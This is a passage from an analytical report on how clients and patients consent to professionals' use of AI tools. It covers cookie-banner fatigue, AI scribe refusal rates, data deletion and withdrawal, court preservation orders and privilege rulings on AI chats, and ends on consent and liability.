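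Farronato and colleagues estimate that one browser-wide choice would benefit users much more than a well-designed banner. Participants spent an average of 7.34 seconds on each neutral banner. At 53 sites a week, that is about six and a half minutes, worth $4 at the average US wage. The researchers estimate that the best banner design would be worth $0.60 per user per week compared with current US practice, plus $0.20 if people also understood what closing the banner does. Replacing banners with one browser-level choice would add a further $3.70. In the survey, 62.4 per cent preferred a browser-level tool.

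The dollar figures assume that people's choices, corrected for mistakes about defaults, measure what is good for them. The model also leaves out the effects of one person's data sharing on others. If Solove is right that people cannot foresee the harms of accepting, the model understates those harms. Most of the gain is time saved, which does not depend on the assumption about choices.

The European Commission proposed a similar change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR, the cookie rules and other digital laws (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Article 88b would have required websites to respect signals from a user's browser. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed it in June 2026. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, attributes the removal to intensive lobbying and calls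 the article the only proposal in the package meant mainly to make life easier for users. In September, 19 digital rights groups asked for Article 88b to be restored (Euractiv, *Simplification des bannières de cookies*).

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 without the browser requirement. Websites would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again, and some cookies, such as those that limit how often a person sees an ad, would no longer need consent (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). US tax preparers already face a stricter rule, since after some refusals they may not ask again at all for a similar purpose.

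None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions will follow, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The Council's text would also state in the GDPR that companies may use personal data to develop and operate AI on the ground of legitimate interest, without consent. Many companies already rely on this ground, but whether they legally can is disputed. The change would mean fewer consent requests, which would spare people's attention but give them no more control.

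### Requests in a clinic

Professional services differ from the web in how many consent requests people receive and who makes them. A hypothetical clinic with five doctors, each seeing 20 patients a day for 220 days a year, has 22,000 appointments a year. If the average patient comes four times a year, the clinic has 5,500 patients. The example also assumes that explaining the scribe takes two minutes, the low end of the Toronto walk-in doctor's estimate for a new patient.

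| | Ask at every visit | Ask once a year |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the clinic makes | 22,000 | 5,500 |
| Requests each doctor makes | 4,400 | 1,100 |
| Requests each patient hears | 4 | 1 |
| Doctors' time per year | 733 hours | 183 hours |

Someone who answered one banner in a year on each of McDonald and Cranor's 1,462 sites would answer about four a day, while this patient hears about four scribe requests a year. Patients are therefore unlikely to tire of scribe requests alone. The doctor, who would repeat the same explanation 20 times a day, has much more reason to shorten it or leave it out. Research on consent fatigue has studied the people who answer requests, but in a clinic the person asking may be at greater risk of it.

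Asking once a year would save the doctor time, but two-thirds of the patients in the English fracture clinic wanted clinicians to ask at every visit or every use. The clinic could give the full explanation once a year and spend 20 seconds at each of the other visits reminding patients that the scribe is on and that they can decline. This would take about 275 hours, well under half the time needed for a full explanation at every visit. The reminder would also let a patient who accepted the scribe at a visit for a sore throat turn it off at a visit about a miscarriage.

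Patients also receive scribe requests alongside many others, such as privacy notices, billing agreements and consent to treatment, and they bring habits of automatic agreement learned online. A separate spoken question is probably less likely to get an automatic answer than another box on a tablet, but it could become just as routine if the doctor always asks in the same hurried way.

Trust complicates the comparison. In the cookie experiment, participants were 3 percentage points more likely to accept cookies on sites they had heard of, and another 7 points more likely on sites they normally visited. Their most common reason for accepting was that they trusted the site. A patient presumably trusts a family doctor much more than a website, and may agree without considering the details. This is reasonable if the doctor has checked the vendor, and a doctor can answer questions, unlike a cookie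 banner. But the patient is trusting the doctor, and the recording goes to a company the patient may know nothing about.

Solove's argument about scale is therefore weak for a patient with one clinic, but his argument about combining data still applies. A patient cannot judge what a vendor might learn by matching de-identified transcripts with other datasets, however rarely the clinic asks for consent. Scale could still be a problem for business clients. A company that uses ten law firms, each with three AI tools, would get 30 requests if every firm asked about every tool, and more if the firms asked again for each case.

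The patient surveys by Lawrence, Leiserowitz and Kathiramalai and their colleagues each questioned patients only once, so they cannot measure fatigue, such as whether a patient listens less carefully to the tenth request than to the first. Clinics could test this by randomly assigning some patients to hear the full explanation at every visit and others to hear it once a year with short reminders. After a year, researchers could compare how many patients in each group knew where the recording went and how many had ever asked the doctor to turn the scribe off.

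## Whether clients can refuse

Patients seldom ask a doctor to turn off an AI scribe. Doctors at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California used one in more than 2.5 million visits, and researchers there reported a refusal rate below 0.5 per cent. Patients who did not refuse may have been content with the tool, barely noticed it, or found it hard to say no to a doctor.

### Influence and control

Faden and Beauchamp judge how voluntary a choice is by how much someone else controls it. Coercion, a credible threat the person cannot reasonably resist, is completely controlling. Persuasion, which offers reasons the person can weigh, is not controlling. Manipulation, such as hiding an option or making it hard to pick, can be slightly or highly controlling. A doctor who explains that a scribe lets them look at the patient instead of a screen is persuading, while one who hints that the practice has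 no time for people who decline is threatening them. In Gerke and Simon's invented case, the doctor answers XY's refusal by asking for a specific concern, which falls somewhere between persuasion and a threat.

Clients also feel pressure that nobody intends. A patient with a chronic illness, or a defendant a month before trial, cannot easily replace the professional and has good reason to stay on friendly terms. Alex Rosenblat interviewed more than 20 patients, clinicians, experts and advocates about privacy forms for The Markup's *The form asked my permission to share my health data* (2026). Many of the patients feared that objecting would mark them as inconvenient and make it harder to get care. One of these patients was a lawyer who works as a privacy advocate, so knowing one's rights does not always remove the fear.

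Urgency makes it even harder to object. Staff in a Missouri emergency room handed Gale Oleson, a retired dermatologist with an injured hand, a signature pad and told him to sign before the procedure, without showing him the text. Oleson says staff in such situations have always produced a copy when he insisted. Rosenblat asked for a copy of the consent form while a toddler lay strapped to a movable bed and the surgeon waited. A nurse said she wasn't allowed to give one, and Rosenblat dropped the matter to avoid delaying the operation.

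Trust is harder to classify. Several of the New York patients told Lawrence and colleagues "I trust my doctor" when explaining why they would agree to a scribe. One also trusted the hospital to have had the tool "tested rigorously and approved by the board, lawyers, compliance specialists". Relying on an adviser is an ordinary way to decide and does not make the decision less voluntary. But this patient took the doctor's request as a sign that somebody had checked the vendor, while many clinicians in the same study did not know how the vendor stored the data.

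### Why so few patients refuse

The Kaiser figure comes from a 2025 review by Aaron Tierney and colleagues, which covered 7,260 doctors and 2,576,627 visits. Lawrence and colleagues, who cite the figure, note that it applied where Kaiser used standard notification, such as a sign or a spoken explanation. Kaiser Permanente's own summary of the review states that patients "are informed" that the scribe is in use. Some of the patients counted in the figure may therefore have had the chance to object without being asked anything.

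Other researchers have found more reluctance. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, surveyed 1,003 UK GPs in August 2025. Of the 141 who used a scribe, 89 routinely asked for consent, and 79 of those 89 estimated that no more than 10 per cent of patients declined. Shah, Murtagh and colleagues (2026), in *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, questioned 2,202 Stanford patients by email after visits in which a doctor had used a scribe.

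| Setting | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser, Northern California | Refused the scribe | Under 0.5% |
| UK general practice | Refused when asked, by the GP's estimate | 10% or less, say 79 of 89 GPs |
| Stanford | Had a scribe at the visit, would not want one next time | 18.9% |
| English fracture clinic | Unlikely to opt in | 24.1% |
| NYU Langone, short description | Did not consent | 18.4% |
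| NYU Langone, longer description | Did not consent | 44.7% |

The results come from different patients who answered different questions, and those in the last three rows were not facing a doctor who wanted to start recording. The Stanford result is the most informative. Clinicians there had to notify patients before recording, and patients could decline, yet 416 people who had just had a recorded visit would rather not have another recorded visit with the same clinician.

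Real acceptance still explains most of the low refusal rate. At Stanford, 73.6 per cent of respondents wanted the scribe next time. In Kaiser's own survey of 118 patients after visits with a scribe, two-thirds were comfortable with it, 26 per cent were neutral and 8 per cent felt some discomfort. Shah and colleagues did not ask the Stanford patients for reasons, so some of the reluctant ones may have been happy to try the scribe and then disliked it. Nearly 60 per cent of the Stanford respondents were 70 or older, and the survey had no response rate.

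Limited notice probably explains part of the rest. A patient who walks past a sign has not declined, and agreement at NYU Langone fell after a longer description, which suggests that some people accept because they have been told little. The British figures fit this, since ten of the 89 GPs who routinely asked thought that more than 10 per cent of their patients said no. But the GPs were estimating from memory, and "10 per cent or less" is also compatible with Kaiser's rate.

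The evidence for pressure is weaker because it consists mostly of opinions. An internist at NYU Langone asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?", and one patient there suggested that front-desk staff ask instead so that people don't feel pressed to agree. In the English fracture clinic, Kathiramalai and colleagues found that a clinician's recommendation would make 19 of 54 patients more likely to consent and 6 less likely, while 29 would not change their minds. A recommendation can persuade people as well as make refusal awkward, so the 19 would not necessarily all be responding to pressure.

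Small pilots provide little evidence about whether clients can refuse. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a study in palliative medicine, two trainee doctors asked 21 patients for consent and all agreed. If one patient in ten were inclined to refuse, all 21 would still agree about one time in nine.

The figures suggest that a clear majority of patients accept scribes and that a minority, perhaps one in five, would rather not have one but agree anyway. Many of this minority may think the matter too small to be worth an awkward moment, and agreeing for that reason is still a free choice. The low refusal rate is more worrying for patients with a serious reason to refuse. Kaiser Permanente reports that the doctors who used the scribe were more likely to work in mental health, emergency medicine or primary care. Psychiatric patients have some of the most sensitive things to say, and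 emergency patients are the least able to object.

### Forms with no way to say no

Asking for consent on a form before the visit would spare patients from refusing a doctor in person, but their choice would then depend on the form's design. Rosenblat registered for appointments at more than a dozen health systems in seven US states to see whether patients could decline to share their data. At a women's health clinic in Virginia, the online privacy notice asked for permission to share records through a health information exchange, a network that lets providers look up a patient's records at other organisations. The notice described "Say No Thanks" as an option, but the form had a single button, "I accept". Rosenblat ignored it, clicked "Continue" and got an error message that the form was mandatory.

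Refusing meant leaving the form and emailing an address in the notice. An employee replied the same day with an opt-out form, but the company might not have processed it before the appointment, and opting out does not retrieve records already sent. When Rosenblat asked about this, the company agreed to opt Rosenblat out in advance. Rosenblat clicked "I accept" only after that, and typed "I opt out of HIE" in the box meant for a name. Rosenblat (2026) later described opting out at a major hospital, which involved a notary and employees who gave wrong information.

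Lior Strahilevitz, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told The Markup that the Virginia form was a dark pattern, a design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. Lucia Savage, a former privacy chief at the federal health IT office, attributed it to carelessness, with paper forms pasted onto a web page. The explanation matters for assigning blame, but the patient cannot refuse in either case. It is also hard to establish, because three companies had a part in the clinic's check-in process and none gave The Markup a clear answer about who had designed it. One of them, Phreesia, handles consent forms for about one in six patient visits in the United States.

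The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) confirmed to The Markup that nothing in HIPAA prohibits a provider from making patients accept its privacy notice. By contrast, a tax preparer who makes consent a condition of service usually invalidates it. HIPAA does require providers to ask patients to acknowledge receiving the notice, but if a patient declines, the provider only has to record why there is no signature. HHS proposed dropping the acknowledgement in 2021 and is now finalising the rule, which would remove a pointless signature without making it easier to opt out. Stacey Tovino, a law professor whom The Markup paid as a consultant, would require every notice of a right to opt out to include a link for doing so.

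These forms were for record sharing, and a request to use an AI scribe need not repeat their faults. Prince Edward Island asks for consent without involving the doctor or a rigid form. Patients there can answer an electronic questionnaire in advance. According to Health PEI's *Resource Guide Documenting AI Scribe Consent in the Provincial EMR 2026*, those who have not done so read a printed privacy notice, return to the desk and answer three questions from an office assistant, nurse or other member of staff. A receptionist can record a refusal without having to change how they work.

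### Who writes the notes

When a patient refuses an AI scribe, someone must write the note by hand, but several Canadian provinces promise that refusing will not affect the patient's care. According to Atiku, Ontario's privacy commissioner requires clinics to look after people who refuse a scribe, or later change their minds, about as well as those who accept one. Manitoba lets patients change their consent, so a patient could accept the scribe for blood pressure checks and exclude it from conversations about depression.

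Prince Edward Island gives the most detail on how to refuse. Under Health PEI's *AI Scribe Privacy Notice*, patients may refuse before or during a visit, for that visit or for all visits. The consent script, Health PEI's *AI Scribe*, adds that consent continues until the patient withdraws it. To withdraw, patients need only tell the office staff or the clinician, according to the Government of Prince Edward Island's *AI Scribe Pilot Program*. Of the four provinces' documents, only Saskatchewan's checklist includes a question about staff to take notes by hand. If a patient refuses and no note-taker is available, the clinician has to do the extra work, and Atiku found that few of the 74 documents analyzed specify who writes the notes or whether the clinic should lengthen the appointment.

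Estimates of how much work a refusal creates differ. Kaiser credits its scribe with saving nearly 16,000 hours of documentation time over 2,576,627 visits, or about 22 seconds a visit. The New Zealand doctors who expected to save between 30 minutes and two hours a day would save 1.5 to 6 minutes a visit if they saw 20 patients a day. If one patient in five declined, as the Stanford survey suggests might happen if refusing were easy, a doctor with 20 patients would write four notes without the scribe. That would add about a minute and a half of work a day on Kaiser's figures, or 6 to 24 minutes on the New Zealand estimates.

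If the lower figures for time saved are right, clinics can easily let people refuse, and a doctor who claims otherwise is exaggerating. But those figures are averages, and some doctors depend on the tool much more than others. Kaiser found that the heaviest users saved the most time. One internist at NYU Langone described typing badly and needing the scribe, and a British GP told Blease and colleagues that losing it would probably mean having to leave the NHS. A patient's refusal is much harder on these doctors, and patients may notice that.

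A promise of equal care can reasonably mean that refusing brings no delay, no shorter appointment and no irritation, but no rule can prevent the patient from losing some of the doctor's attention. In Kaiser's survey, 47 per cent of patients thought their doctor had spent less time looking at the screen when using an AI scribe. A patient who refuses gets a doctor who types, as all patients did before scribes.

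Clinicians are not always free to refuse either. Kaiser therapists whose managers recommend the scribe as a way to catch up on notes will find it hard to offer patients a real alternative. Not all clinicians face this pressure. In the health system described in *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*, about half of the users with access had tried the tool by the end of the study. Some of them stopped or used it only partly, for reasons that included their own or their patients' worries about recording visits.

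### Agreeing and saying less

Patients who find it awkward to refuse can protect themselves by withholding information. Lawrence and colleagues asked 103 patients how a scribe would affect what they said. For a routine physical examination, 63.1 per cent expected no change. But 35.0 per cent said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health, 40.8 per cent about sexual health and 51.5 per cent about illicit activity. One patient, worried about the political climate and women's health information, wrote that she was "terrified" that others could gather the information and use it against her.

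These are predictions, some about hypothetical situations, and nobody compared them with what the patients later told their doctors. People may overstate their caution in a survey. Among the fracture patients, who had less to hide, 16 of 54 agreed that they would be less open and 24 disagreed. Still, 7 of the 17 Toronto doctors in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* described patients holding back or asking them to stop recording. One patient wanted the scribe off for a very sensitive matter even after his doctor had promised to delete the recording. The doctor suspected that the patient objected to anyone else forming an opinion of him, an objection that better data security would not have resolved.

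Refusal rates and general measures of comfort do not reveal self-censorship. In the New York survey of 103 patients, 77 were comfortable with their doctor using a scribe and 53 were more likely to censor themselves about illicit activity, so at least 27 were in both groups. A clinic that counts refusals and asks patients whether they feel comfortable could find no problem while a doctor prescribes a sedative to someone who has not mentioned their drinking.

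An AI scribe may also lead patients to say more, because the doctor isn't typing. One Toronto doctor said that patients with mental health problems felt more heard when a scribe took the notes. In the same clinic, some patients could open up to a more attentive doctor while others hold back because a phone on the desk is recording them. A pause button helps the second group without taking the benefit away from the first, provided that patients know they can ask for a pause when a difficult subject comes up.

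### Companies that set terms for their lawyers

Large companies are in a much better position to refuse. Many give outside law firms written guidelines on fees, staffing and security before any work begins, and these can ban AI, restrict it to approved tools or require permission for each case. The company's own lawyers draft the guidelines calmly and can choose another firm. They don't worry about seeming difficult because the firm expects demands.

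Client instructions forbidding AI are common, although the evidence is indirect. In the Thomson Reuters Institute's survey, 41 per cent of law firms had received conflicting instructions on AI from clients. The share with at least one client who forbids it is at least that high, since the figure excludes firms that had received only prohibitions. The figure does not measure how many clients issue bans, and one cautious bank could account for the prohibition at several firms.

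Most corporate legal staff in that survey did not know whether their outside firms used AI, so they could not tell whether a firm had broken a ban. A company can make its terms enforceable by requiring firms to record which AI tools they use on each case, reserving the right to inspect those records, and withholding payment when a firm breaks the rules. A blanket ban is harder to police than a list of approved tools because software makers keep adding AI features to programs that lawyers already use.

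Under hourly billing, a ban on AI also raises a company's legal fees, because its lawyers spend longer reading documents. When a patient declines an AI scribe, by contrast, the doctor does the extra work. The higher fees give companies a reason to set conditions on AI use instead of refusing it outright. Someone hiring a lawyer for a divorce could ask for the same conditions, but would have to know that they exist and be able to find and afford another lawyer if the first one refused.

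## What consent controls after it is given

A client who agrees to the use of an AI tool consents to what the professional described at the time. The recording or file may then be stored in several places for weeks or years, under terms that the professional and the vendor can change without involving the client.

### Uses the client did not agree to

A doctor usually asks to record a visit so that software can draft the note. The vendor's terms may also let the vendor use the data to improve its products, as Microsoft's do for Dragon Copilot. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, a patient who was told only about the note has not authorised this second use. US law often permits it anyway, because the vendor can use properly de-identified data without the patient's permission.

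A provider can also change its terms after a client has consented. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, told users of its consumer plans that it would train models on their chats unless they switched a setting off. It would keep the chats of users who allowed this for up to five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic notified account holders, so a client whose lawyer used a personal account would have relied on the lawyer to pass on the notice.

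The tool may acquire new functions even if the contract stays the same. Scribes and decision-support software now produce transcripts, prompts, confidence scores and alternative recommendations as well as notes, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*. Suppose a clinic's scribe gains a feature that screens voices for signs of depression. It records the same sounds as before, but a patient who agreed to its use for note-taking is now also being screened for depression. The earlier consent cannot sensibly cover this, because the patient had no chance to consider it.

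AI agents add a difficulty because they open files nobody chose to give them. An agent told to "prepare for Thursday's negotiation" might search a folder from an older case and send a passage to an outside search service. The lawyer could not have described these disclosures when the client agreed. Asking the client before each step would solve this in principle, but the client would get dozens of requests and probably stop reading them.

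Consent to an agent therefore makes more sense as agreement to limits like those the State Bar of California tells lawyers to set. The client can understand these limits without predicting what the agent will do, but still depends on the firm to enforce them. The New York State Bar Association groups its guideline on agents with those on supervising staff and vendors.

Professionals can also let consent expire. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, argues in EPIC's *Does AI belong in the exam room?* (2026) that doctors should ask for permission to record separately from other paperwork, more than once, and in a form patients can revoke. "Once every 10 years is not enough," she said. A taxpayer's consent usually expires after one year, and a preparer who wants to send the data to a different company needs a new signature. But somebody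 at the firm has to notice when a software update changes the recipient or the purpose.

### What withdrawal can undo

Withdrawing consent works best while the data are still being created. The California Telehealth Resource Center's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026) advises clinicians to stop recording immediately if anyone withdraws. After the visit, the effect of withdrawing depends on which copy the patient wants removed.

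| Copy | What usually happens if the client withdraws |
|---|---|
| Recording in progress | The clinician stops it |
| Stored audio and transcript | The vendor can delete them, but may wait until the retention period ends |
| Approved note | It stays, because the clinic must keep medical records |
| De-identified copy | The vendor may be unable to tell which copy is the client's |
| Model trained on the data | The data's influence remains unless the developer retrains the model |
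| Copy under a court's preservation order | It stays until the court allows deletion |

Even deleting audio can take longer than patients expect. According to Glacis' *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint*, a vendor's summary of a lawsuit against a San Diego health system, a patient alleges that Sharp said the audio would stay on its vendor's servers for about 30 days and could not be deleted immediately. This is one side's account, but a fixed deletion schedule could easily lead to such an answer.

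Under the GDPR, an organisation that relied on consent must stop using the data when the person withdraws, and must delete it unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. Withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful, so if a company trains a model on a patient's data in March with valid consent and the patient withdraws in June, the March training remains lawful.

Whether the company can remove the patient's data from that model is partly a technical matter. Training slightly adjusts a model's internal numbers, often billions of them, in response to each piece of text. No part of the finished model corresponds to one patient's transcript, so an engineer cannot find and delete it. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the transcript, which can cost millions of dollars for a large model. Developers can reduce the cost by splitting the training data and training a separate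 component on each part, but they have to design the system that way from the start. Cheaper techniques, known as machine unlearning, are meant to cancel the influence of particular data after training, but it is hard to check that they have fully worked.

Training on a transcript probably poses little danger to the patient, since a stranger can seldom recover anything from one transcript among millions. Models are most likely to repeat text that appeared many times in the training data. But a patient who objects on principle to training a company's product can prevent further use by withdrawing consent but cannot undo training that has already happened. So for training, the choice before the recording matters far more than the right to withdraw afterwards.

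### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

A court can also order a provider to keep data it has promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for copyright infringement. They argued that chats OpenAI was deleting might contain evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that this overrode its users' privacy choices, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

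The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most business use of OpenAI's API. It did not cover Enterprise and Edu, or customers whose agreements meant OpenAI stored none of their data. A therapist who pasted session notes into a Plus account that June and deleted the chat the same evening would have left a copy on OpenAI's servers. The client had no part in the lawsuit and would probably never have heard of the order.

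OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after the parties agreed to lift it. The company resumed deleting chats within 30 days of a user's request, but kept a limited amount of its April to September data under restricted access. So ending the order did not immediately complete the deletions users had requested while it was in force.

Later in the same litigation, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, and Stein upheld that order on 5 January 2026. Stein reasoned in part that users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to a company that keeps them in the normal course of business. A client's agreement to let a professional use such a tool could make the disclosure look more voluntary, and so weaken a later objection.

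No contract can rule out a court order, so a professional who promises a client that data "will be deleted after 30 days" is promising too much. An accurate version is "The company normally deletes it after 30 days, unless a court tells it to keep it." Providers can only preserve data they have, so the order to OpenAI did not affect customers whose data the company never stored.

### Access to the recording

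Patients who let a doctor record them may not be entitled to hear the recording, though they may reasonably expect to. In August 2026, in Raphael v. Mantei, a Washington State court refused to order The Vancouver Clinic to give Gail Renee Raphael the audio of a video appointment. Microsoft's AI scribe had recorded the appointment, which Law360 Healthcare Authority's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* dates to March. Raphael and her doctor discussed the doctor's failed attempts to find her a rheumatologist, and at the end the doctor told Raphael that she was withdrawing as her physician.

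Washington law entitles patients to see and copy their recorded health care information within 15 working days of a written request, but exempts information compiled and used solely for litigation, quality assurance, peer review or administrative purposes. The court defined an administrative purpose as one "for the internal operation or use of an institution". It found that helping a doctor write up a visit met this definition and held that the recording was exempt. This account comes from Henry's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, published by the American Medical Association (AMA), which had filed a brief supporting the clinic.

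The AMA and two state associations compared the recording to dictation or handwritten notes, which doctors use to prepare the record and which contain no professional judgement until the doctor approves the final version. Doctors do use the audio this way, but handwritten notes contain what the doctor thought worth writing down, whereas a recording captures what both people said. If the approved note attributes the doctor's words to the patient, or leaves out the patient's account of a side effect, the audio is the best evidence of the mistake. In Raphael's visit, the patient also had an obvious reason to want the exact words.

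The ruling concerns one state's statute and, as a trial court decision, does not bind other courts. It also depends on the word "solely". If a vendor used the same recordings to develop its products, patients could argue that the recordings served more than the clinic's administration. Rules can differ elsewhere. The GDPR gives people a general right to a copy of their personal data, which can include recordings, and guidance on AI scribes from the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia has a section on access, correction and retention.

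A right of access would also conflict with quick deletion. A clinic that deletes audio after 14 days, as UCLA Health does, could erase a recording before Washington's 15-working-day deadline for answering a request for it. Quick deletion reduces the risk of a leak but makes it harder for patients to prove what a doctor said. To address both concerns, clinics could delete on schedule unless a patient asks for a copy first. Until they do, a patient who wants a record of a difficult conversation can ask the doctor for permission to record it.

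### Other people in the file

Client files often contain information about people who are not clients. A divorce file contains the other spouse's bank statements and the children's school reports, and a company's file may list its employees' salaries. The client's consent releases the lawyer from a duty owed to the client, but it cannot waive the rights that those other people have under privacy law, a contract or a court order.

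Asking everyone discussed for consent is rarely practical. An opponent in a lawsuit has good reason to refuse, and asking a patient's estranged brother for permission to record a conversation about him would reveal that the patient is seeing a therapist. Consent therefore offers almost no protection to people discussed in their absence. They depend on the professional to choose a safe tool and leave out information the task does not need.

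People who are present are easier to ask for consent, and all-party consent laws require asking them. The law firm Alston & Bird advises health care organisations to check whether spouses and caretakers at a visit know about the recording. A spouse who objects can leave or stay silent, but either is a problem if the patient needs the spouse's help to describe the symptoms.

Even when witnesses, opposing lawyers or business counterparts agree to an AI recording, the New York City Bar Association's Formal Opinion 2026-2 advises lawyers to be cautious. One danger is that a witness's hesitant first account becomes a word-for-word transcript that the other side may demand. The witness may not have thought of that when agreeing, and the lawyer, who represents someone else, has little reason to point it out.

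### Privilege and the provider's terms

Lawyer-client privilege keeps communications between a client and a lawyer out of court if they were made to get or give legal advice and the two intended to keep them confidential and did. A related rule, the work product doctrine, protects material prepared for litigation. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York considered whether either rule covered a defendant's chats with an AI tool.

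Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, was facing charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, he used Claude to prepare reports on possible defence arguments, although his lawyers had not told him to. He entered some information he had learned from them and later shared the reports with them. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude, and the government asked the court to let it read them.

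Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled that neither rule applied. Claude is not a lawyer, so the chats were not communications with one, and Rakoff wrote that this alone defeated the privilege claim. He also found that the chats were not confidential and that Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice from it, though he thought the last point was closer. Sending the documents to the lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

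Rakoff based his finding on confidentiality largely on the privacy policy that Claude's users accept. He read it as allowing Anthropic to collect their inputs and the model's outputs, train on them, and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators, even without a subpoena. In his view the policy "clearly puts Claude's users on notice", so Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. Rakoff added that any privileged information from the lawyers lost its protection once Heppner shared it with Claude and Anthropic. The browsing studies found that almost nobody reads such policies, but the court counted Heppner's acceptance of the terms against him without asking whether he knew what they said.

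A commentary published by Lawfare accepts the outcome but criticises Judge Rakoff for making a defendant's right to prepare a defence depend on a company's terms of service. The criticism is persuasive. Email and cloud storage providers also reserve the right to disclose data in some circumstances, yet lawyers and clients use them every day without losing privilege. Rakoff responded to comparisons with ordinary software by saying that privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", which a user cannot have with Claude. That supports his ruling that a chatbot is not a lawyer, but it does not explain why a provider's standard terms should end the confidentiality of a document meant for a real lawyer. The Northern District of New York Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling and, as its title indicates, treats the chatbot as something a person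 talks to.

Other courts have protected AI material under the work product doctrine. On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced the Heppner decision orally, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan ruled in Warner v. Gilbarco that a plaintiff representing herself did not have to hand over material showing her use of AI in the case (Perkins Coie, *Heppner and Gilbarco*). Work product loses protection only if it is disclosed to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one, and an AI company is not normally an opponent. Syracuse, Goldrich and colleagues (2026), in *Attorney Professionalism Forum*, warn that the doctrine does not generally protect a client's own messages to a lawyer once the client has shared them with a chatbot. Desai and Haars (2026), in *AI Privilege and Discovery in View of Heppner and Morgan*, contrast Heppner with Morgan v. V2X, a Colorado decision from 30 March, and conclude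 that the outcome depends largely on the facts.

The Texas Business Court differed from Rakoff on 3 June 2026, in Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital. Judge Grant Dorfman read the disputed ChatGPT conversations privately and ruled that a non-lawyer's chats, prepared in anticipation of litigation, can be work product under Texas rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). The plaintiff still had to disclose which discovery materials (documents the parties exchange before trial) it had given to ChatGPT, according to National Law Review's *Everything’s Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (2026). The order let the opponent learn what had happened to its own data while the chats stayed private.

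The disagreement comes partly from differences in the rules. The Texas rules and the federal rules for civil cases expressly protect material that a party prepares for litigation, with or without a lawyer. Rakoff, in a criminal case, read New York federal precedents as protecting mainly the lawyer's thinking. A client in a civil dispute therefore has a better chance of keeping AI chats private than a criminal defendant, who may have more to lose.

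None of these rulings decides what happens when a lawyer puts a client's file into an AI tool with the client's consent. Rakoff suggested that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, within the privilege. That helps lawyers who control the tool and have a confidentiality agreement with its maker. The client's consent adds little, because it lets the lawyer share the information but does not bind the provider to keep it secret. A product's label is not a reliable guide either. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* argues that several "business" and "enterprise" products have terms that protect users no better than those of consumer services.

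Clients can also lose privilege through their own use of AI, by recording a call with an AI notetaker or asking a chatbot to explain the lawyer's advice. The New York rule that bars lawyers from recording clients without consent does not bind clients. The New York City Bar advises lawyers who know that a client is recording a call with AI to explain the disadvantages. Syracuse and colleagues suggest raising the subject when the client hires the lawyer, and offer a clause under which neither side records the other with AI unless both have agreed in advance.

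## How consent moves liability

A professional who records a client, or sends a client's file to an AI company, may be breaking a law or a professional duty. The client's consent usually removes the breach, and a record lets the professional prove consent later. Consent mainly protects professionals against claims over the recording or disclosure itself. In some US states those claims are worth thousands of dollars per client, even when the client has lost nothing. Consent does not normally excuse carelessness, so a patient who agreed to an AI scribe can still sue a doctor who signs a note listing the wrong drug.

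### What consent excuses

California's recording law applies only if someone in a confidential conversation did not consent, so a patient who agreed has no claim about being recorded. A lawyer who gets informed consent does not breach the confidentiality rule by using a self-learning tool, and a tax preparer with a valid signed form does not commit a crime by sending a return abroad. In each case the professional needs evidence of consent. A doctor who asked aloud and wrote nothing down may have followed the law, but will find that hard to prove two years later, after several thousand other appointments, so clinics want a signature, a ticked box or a note in the chart.

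Consent covers only what the client agreed to. In US v. Hollern, a chiropractor had signed forms from patients but was still convicted because the recordings were used for a different purpose. A form that mentions only note-taking would give a clinic little protection if its vendor trained a model on identifiable recordings.

A negligence claim depends on whether the professional took reasonable care, and a client's agreement to a tool does not settle that. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, reports that AI scribes make hard-to-detect mistakes that can lead to medical errors and lawsuits. Suppose a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the draft note omits it, the doctor approves the draft, and a colleague later prescribes penicillin. The patient's consent to the recording did not cover the omission, and the doctor who approved the note remains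 answerable for it.

A hospital could try to close this gap by asking patients to give up negligence claims in advance. In Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce such a form that a patient had signed on admission to a university hospital. The court reasoned that people cannot do without hospital care and have little power to bargain over its terms. Courts are much more willing to enforce the waivers that gyms and ski resorts use, because customers can stay away.

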